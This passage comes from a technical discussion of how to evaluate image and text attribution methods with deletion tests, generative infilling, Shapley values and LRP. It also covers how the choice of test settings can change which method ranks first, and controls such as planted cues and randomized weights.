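Agreement between tests doesn't prove faithfulness. Blücher and colleagues judged each ranking by how far it departed from the most common one, but the most common ranking can be wrong even when forty tests agree on it.

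They also measured how much a method gains when it shares a fill with the test. They calculated Shapley values with each of four fills and tested each version with all four. Under SRG, the matching version won in three of the four tests and lost the other by 0.0015. It beat the worst mismatch by about 0.04 to 0.07. When the older inpainting algorithm filled the gaps, the matching Shapley values scored 0.47, the worst mismatch scored 0.40 and LRP scored 0.35. Sharing a fill therefore changed the order among the Shapley versions, but even the worst of them stayed ahead of LRP.

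This order partly changed with a different generator. In a deletion test with diffusion fills, the lead over the random map was 0.22 for the best Shapley version, 0.21 for LRP and 0.20 for the weaker Shapley version, so the best Shapley version's lead over LRP almost disappeared. Diffusion was too slow for calculating Shapley values, so no method shared its generator with this test. But the test also removed patches in only one direction, so it isn't certain that the lack of a shared generator caused the change. Nobody has measured how much a method would gain from sharing a diffusion model with the test.

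### Choosing the winner through the settings

If the removal rule can change the winner, someone can choose the rule to get the winner they want. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) treat this as an attack on the evaluation. Their opening example compares three methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using two common fills, with lower scores being better.

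| Attribution method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from inputs with parts removed. LRP ranks last when the deleted regions are filled with noise and first when they are filled with blur. Either fill would look unremarkable in a paper, so a reader who saw results for only one would have no reason to suspect that the ranking depends on the fill.

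Wickstrøm and colleagues define two versions of the attack, both limited to settings that other researchers would accept. *Intra-manipulation* picks the setting that gives one method its best score. *Inter-manipulation* picks the setting that maximises the favoured method's score minus the sum of its rivals' scores, so it can also succeed by making the rivals look worse. The signs are reversed here because lower is better in the table. LRP gets 20.23 + 23.94 − 25.19 = 18.98 with noise and 22.96 + 24.87 − 19.31 = 28.52 with blur, so someone promoting LRP would choose blur. Saliency gets 28.90 with noise and 21.22 with blur, so someone promoting Saliency would choose noise.

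Faithfulness tests are easy to manipulate because they have so many settings. Besides the fill, the tester chooses how many pixels to remove at each step, how to turn the curve into one number, and whether to rescale the attributions first. A test that compares a heat map with a marked region usually has one setting or none. A generative fill adds more settings, including the generative model, its training data, the prompt, the number of denoising steps, and the number of fills per hole.

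This matters even if no one cheats. Suppose three methods are equally good and the winner in each set-up is random. A researcher who tries five independent set-ups then has an 87% chance of finding at least one where their own method comes first. Real set-ups are related, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above one in three.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks methods across many settings instead of one. This reduces the influence of any single convenient choice, but the result still depends on which settings are included. On MNIST, a simple average of the two ranks puts Saliency first with 1.5 and LRP second with 2. If the tester added a slightly stronger blur that ranked the methods in the same order as the first blur, the two methods would tie. A third blur with the same order would put LRP ahead. Several inpainters trained on similar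 photographs could also skew an average, because they would tend to restore the same evidence and favour the same maps.

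## What an infilled score can still show about the classifier

The ranking of heat maps may change with the removal rule, but each score on a filled input still measures the classifier. If a fill lowers the "goldfish" score from 0.9 to 0.3 and the rest of the picture stays the same, the classifier f responded to that change, whichever generator made it. The average over fills is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which fills produced it.

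### Large drops

A large drop shows that the replacement changed the classifier's output, but not that the removed part supported the class, because the fill may have added evidence against the class. In Kim and colleagues' example, replacing a comma with "not" cut the positive score by 0.522, although the comma carried no sentiment. The same can happen with images. If an inpainter paints a crab in a quarter of its fills for a patch of empty water, and each crab lowers the "goldfish" score by 0.8, the water gets a deletion score of 0.2.

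The score can also drop because the new image is strange. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) gives this ambiguity as a reason not to remove features. Its method generates a counterfactual version of each image and copies features from it into the original. The tester then knows exactly what replaced the evidence, and the result describes a contrast between those two images.

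A claim that part of an image supported a label is incomplete unless it says what that part is being compared with. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that no fill, including inpainting, has a theoretical justification as truly free of information. If the score fell on fills that contain only open water, a tester can defend the claim that the fish supported "goldfish" more than open water would have.

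The score can also rise after a deletion, either because the original content counted against the class or because the fill added evidence for it. Rises and falls cancel in the average, so the average drop can be small even when individual scores change a lot in both directions.

### Drops near zero

A drop near zero has at least three possible causes. The classifier may not use the removed part, the generator may have put the evidence back, or the retained part may hold other evidence that is enough for the classifier. The two-variable example can show all three. X1 and X2 agree in 95% of inputs, the input is (1, 1), and the tester deletes X1:

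| What the classifier returns | Role of X1 | Average drop with conditional infilling | Drop when X1 becomes 0 | Same, but with X2 already at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | used, but usually reconstructed | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if either variable is 1 | redundant | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The infilled scores are almost the same for all three classifiers. The tester can identify the second classifier by looking only at fills that changed X1. To separate the other two, the tester also has to remove X2, the other source of evidence.

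Both checks use inputs where the variables disagree, which make up only 5% of the data. With photographs, the corresponding inputs may be far rarer, and the classifier's output on them may be erratic. So a tester who wants to explain a score of zero has to use the kind of input that infilling was meant to avoid.

### Two classifiers on the same fills

A safer conclusion is available when a tester saves the filled images and runs a second classifier, h, on them. The difference between the two deletion scores is

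D_f − D_h = [f(x) − h(x)] − E[f(x_R, z) − h(x_R, z)].

Each bracket compares the two classifiers on the same input, so a difference in scores can come only from the classifiers. A lucky or unlucky draw of fills affects both.

The generator still determines the inputs on which the classifiers are compared. Two classifiers with no input in common can get nearly equal scores, as the classifiers that read only X1 or only X2 did. Equal scores therefore don't show that two classifiers work in the same way, though a difference in scores is informative. The scores also depend on how confident each classifier is about the original photograph. If h gives it 0.6, that output can't fall by more than 0.6, while the output of a classifier that starts at 0.9 can fall by up to 0.9.

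The masks and fills also have to be identical. Tests that steer the fill with the classifier's gradient or its second-choice class break this condition, because each classifier then gets its own fills. Tests that use each classifier's own heat map to choose the mask break it too. The most common use of a deletion test, comparing two heat maps for one classifier, also fails because the two maps mask different parts of the image.

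### How well the retained part predicts the output

If the generator is accurate, the average score over the fills is also the best forecast of the classifier's output for someone who can see only the retained part, where "best" means having the smallest expected squared error. In the two-variable example, if someone sees only that X2 is 1, the best forecast for the classifier that reads X1 is 0.95.

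This could be useful to a hospital that wants to know which measurements it can skip without changing a model's predictions. The hospital can skip even a measurement the model reads directly, if it can infer the value from the others. A more accurate generator always helps with this, whereas in the deletion test it made the reliance on X1 harder to see.

The tester should report the spread of the scores as well as their average. If the original input scores 0.5 and the fills score 0 or 1 equally often, the deletion score is zero, even though it is almost impossible to predict the classifier's output from the retained part.

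Neither reading covers how the classifier computes its score. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion tests do not constrain the computation between the input and the score. A classifier might recognise the goldfish by its eye in the original image and by a fin in the infilled one, yet give both images the same score. The paper investigates this by optimising heat maps directly for the insertion curve and then examining the network's hidden computation.

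### Randomized weights and an independent judge

Several controls can help explain why a score is high or low. Randomizing the classifier's weights tests whether the score depends on what the classifier learned. The near-zero score for "hot" failed this check. Passing the check proves less than failing it, because a score can change with the weights and still depend mostly on the generator.

This control would be especially useful for tests that steer the fill with a classifier's gradient. Wang and Wang took an untrained VGG-16, which labelled 0.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and changed the photographs along its gradient by amounts that people can't see. Its accuracy rose to 99.96%, compared with 72.2% for the trained network on the ordinary photographs. Gradient steering can therefore determine a classifier's output even when the classifier has learned nothing. If a steered deletion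 test gave an untrained network the same smooth, falling curve, the curve would be a product of the steering.

An independent judge, either a person or a separate model, checks whether the fill has put a goldfish back in the image. The tester can then report the drop in the classifier's score separately for fills with and without a goldfish.

The judge should also record what else appears in the fill. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) proves that if two generators both produce the requested attributes, no measure based only on those attributes can distinguish them. A judge who checks only for goldfish would pass both a fill of plain water and a fill containing a crab, although the crab may lower the classifier's score much more.

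### Random masks and several generators

A random mask of equal size tests whether the location of the removed pixels matters or only their number. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) checks its regenerated inputs against an equal number of random deletions.

In text, the control can be informative. Pham and colleagues retrained classifiers on film reviews after removing 10% of the words. Accuracy was 89.2% when the words were chosen at random, 76.2% when input marginalization chose them and 74.6% when plain deletion did. Both methods lowered accuracy much more than random removal and differed little from each other, so both clearly found words that were useful for the task, though not necessarily to the original classifier.

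With images, counting the deleted pixels isn't enough. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of very large images, warns that deletion can reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content. Wang and Wang found that masking random pixels at first lowered VGG-16's score faster than masking the pixels chosen by Grad-CAM, which produces solid heat maps. Masking a random subset of the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the score faster than either method alone, so scattering and location both contributed.

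That experiment filled the holes with zeros and noise. An inpainter probably reverses the bias, because it repairs scattered holes more easily than solid ones. A random mask then appears to have little effect, so almost any solid heat map will beat it. As with Stratified Inpainting, moving or rotating the tested mask gives a fairer control.

The steps also have to be small enough for the size of the evidence. In the very large images, the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the pixels, so a first step that removes 1% can delete all of it. The curve then can't show whether the map ranked the evidence first or merely near the top. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* uses a logarithmic scale for this reason.

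Repeating the test with several generators can reveal the quirks of any one of them, but it can't detect evidence that they all restore. If the score falls with one inpainter and not with others, the tester should examine that inpainter's fills before attributing the drop to the classifier. A set that includes a fill drawn without the context is more useful than three similar inpainters, and it works best alongside the two-rule reporting that revealed GRAIL's reversals.

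### Counting only the changed fills

A tester could also leave out the fills that return the original. Dividing the deletion score by 1 − r, where r is the chance of getting the original back, gives the mean drop over the changed fills:

d = D / (1 − r).

In the two-variable example, r is 0.95 and D is 0.05, so d is 1, which is correct for a classifier that relies completely on X1.

The correction also fixes the deletion curve. With ordinary conditional infilling, the areas for the right and wrong orderings differed by only 0.025. If the tester counts only the changed fills, the score falls to 0 after deleting X1 but stays at 1 after deleting X2. With both deleted, it is about 0.05 in either order, because about 5% of the changed fills still have X1 = 1. The areas become 0.26 for the right ordering and 0.76 for the wrong one, a gap of 0.5, which is the same as with the zero mask.

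The cost depends on how rare the changed fills are:

| | X1 | "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the original returns | 0.95 | 0.9997 |
| Average number of draws per changed fill | 20 | about 3,300 |
| Draws for a 95% chance of at least one | 59 | about 10,000 |
| Average wait at four seconds per draw | 80 seconds | 3.7 hours |

FUD's image sampler takes four seconds to run. A tester would need many changed fills to get a stable average at every step of the curve for every photograph.

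This takes much less computation for text, because BERT gives a probability for every token. The tester can remove the original word, rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, and run the classifier with each of the most likely remaining words in its place.

Pham and colleagues' objection applies here. When BERT assigns almost all the probability to the original word, every other word is very unlikely in that context, so inserting one would bring back the out-of-distribution problem.

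The objection is a good one for "hot". The next candidate, "compressed", has a probability of 0.0001 and makes little sense in a sentence about preparing balloons for takeoff. Every other candidate is below 0.0001. But a word can be very unlikely in its context and still make good English. In a review that complains that a director "spends too much time wallowing", BERT gives "much" 0.9987 and "little" 0.0011. With "little", the sentence still makes sense but the complaint is reversed, so this is the kind of replacement that would show whether the classifier uses the word.

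Such extreme cases are also atypical. When BERT's first suggestion for a film review is the original word, that word's average probability is about 0.82. At that probability, about one draw in six would produce a different word.

The objection also fits poorly with Pham and colleagues' own finding that deleting one word lowers accuracy only slightly, which they used to question whether replacements need to be realistic. Classifiers that stay accurate when a word is missing will probably stay accurate when one word is odd, though instruction-following models may not.

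More seriously, the correction relies on the least reliable part of the generator's output. Once "much" is removed, "little" gets about 85% of the rescaled weight, so d is mostly the effect of that single word. Small errors in BERT's probabilities also matter more. The error bound from the total variation distance grows by a factor of up to 1/(1 − r), which is 20 for X1 and about 3,300 for "hot".

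Some fills that differ from the original word also keep its evidence, as "fantastic" did when it replaced "great". In a sentence about "John Deere equipment", BERT ranks "machinery" second, behind "equipment" itself, and the correction counts "machinery" as a change.

With images, a judge has to decide which fills changed, and even a good judge's errors can distort the estimate. Suppose that 95 fills in 100 restore the goldfish and lower the score by 0.02, while the other five leave it out and lower the score by 0.8. If the judge labels all five of those correctly but also labels 5% of the restored fills "changed", nearly half of the fills with that label will contain a goldfish, and the estimated drop will be 0.42 instead of 0.8.

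The correction is therefore most useful when r is moderate. A tester should report r and the number of changed fills alongside the corrected score, because a drop of 0.8 averaged over two odd fills is much weaker evidence than the same drop over two hundred ordinary ones. The correction can't be applied at r = 1, as in BERT's rounded probability for "front" in "in front of a large crowd", because there are no changed fills to average.

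### Classifiers with a planted cue

The most direct control is a classifier with a known dependence, because the tester can check the infilled score against that dependence. No published study appears to have tested an infilled deletion score with a planted cue, but two come close.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. They had the healthy original of every altered scan, and used this setup to study Integrated Gradients, which compares an image with a reference image. Its heat maps got gradually worse as the reference moved from the true original through generated healthy scans to an all-zero image.

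The same data could test infilling. A tester would cut out the implanted object, fill the hole with an inpainter, and compare the resulting drop in the classifier's score with the drop on the healthy original. The classifier is the same in both cases, so any difference between the drops would come from the fill.

It could also settle a question that Geiger and colleagues left open. They ran deletion tests on real medical images with three simple fills: the image's mean, the midpoint of its brightness range, and the average healthy image. The results changed with the fill. A map confined to the region that experts had marked as diseased should have done well, but it wasn't consistently among the best. Either the classifier used information outside that region or the altered images confused it, and the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations. With an implanted object, the classifier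 is much less likely to be using information from elsewhere in the image, since the object is the only systematic difference between the two halves.

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) vary how strongly a shortcut predicts the label. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a real sign of it, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray of a patient with heart disease. They build training sets where the shortcut appears in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples, and train a classifier on each. A diffusion model then adds or removes the shortcut in a balanced set of test images. If the classifiers trained on more biased data react more strongly to these edits, the method has detected the shortcut.

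This design tests a targeted edit. A separate classifier steers the diffusion model towards an image with or without the pacemaker, so the model can't simply put it back. Ordinary infilling has no such instruction, and it could fail in an awkward way if the generator learned from the same biased data. The numbers below are invented, and assume that the generator can recognise the disease from the rest of the image:

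| Diseased images with the cue | Drop when the cue is really gone | Chance that the generator restores it | Infilled deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

When the generator is trained on the same biased data as the classifier, it learns to restore the deleted cue. The classifier that depends most on the cue then gets the same score as one that ignores it. An experiment with planted cues should therefore include both a generator trained on the classifier's data and one trained on balanced data.

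The cue must also favour one class over the others. Wang and Wang changed a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that one corner pixel contributed most to the raw score of every class. The pixel raised all the scores equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. A deletion test based on probabilities would show no drop for that pixel, because adding the same amount to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities.

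### Explaining the classifier without a generator

Another option is to do without the generator. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue that using a generated image to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another, and that it is difficult to tell whether such an image reflects the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned about how images look, or artifacts of the optimization.

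Their argument concerns counterfactual images, which a program searches for until the classifier changes its answer. It also applies to steered deletion tests, because they involve a similar search. Plain infilling doesn't, so it avoids the third source of confusion. The other two can be partly separated if the tester keeps the individual fills and their scores, but not if only the average is published.

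Kelly and colleagues start with a scan that the classifier calls healthy and look for a small edit that makes it answer "diseased":

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Use ReX, an attribution tool, to find a minimal set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the "diseased" answer.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy scan, at the centre of where those pixels lay.
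4. Move the brightness values in the rectangle step by step towards the values of those pixels, running the classifier after each step.
5. If the answer doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

They tested two versions of this method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The better version changed the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin photographs within 0.48. It outperformed a GAN and a diffusion model when only small changes counted as successes. On the skin photographs, both generators succeeded more often when larger changes counted too.

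The GAN's images also resembled one another much more than the originals did. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the GAN had learned one edit that worked for nearly every image, perhaps helped by a shortcut in the classifier. They can't say how much the GAN and the classifier each contributed, which illustrates their point. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the generators because both used default training settings.

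The method still depends on the choice of fill. ReX finds its pixels by covering parts of the image with a fixed value, usually zero, so the faults of fixed-value masking can affect which pixels it picks. The search also continues until the classifier changes its answer, and the method transfers brightness values without their arrangement, so the result may look nothing like a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to expose the classifier's weaknesses, such as diagnosing cancer from a meaningless patch.

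Unlike a deletion test, the edit shows what change would be enough to turn a "healthy" answer into a "diseased" one, not how much the classifier relied on a particular region of the original scan. To measure that reliance, a tester still has to replace the region with something.
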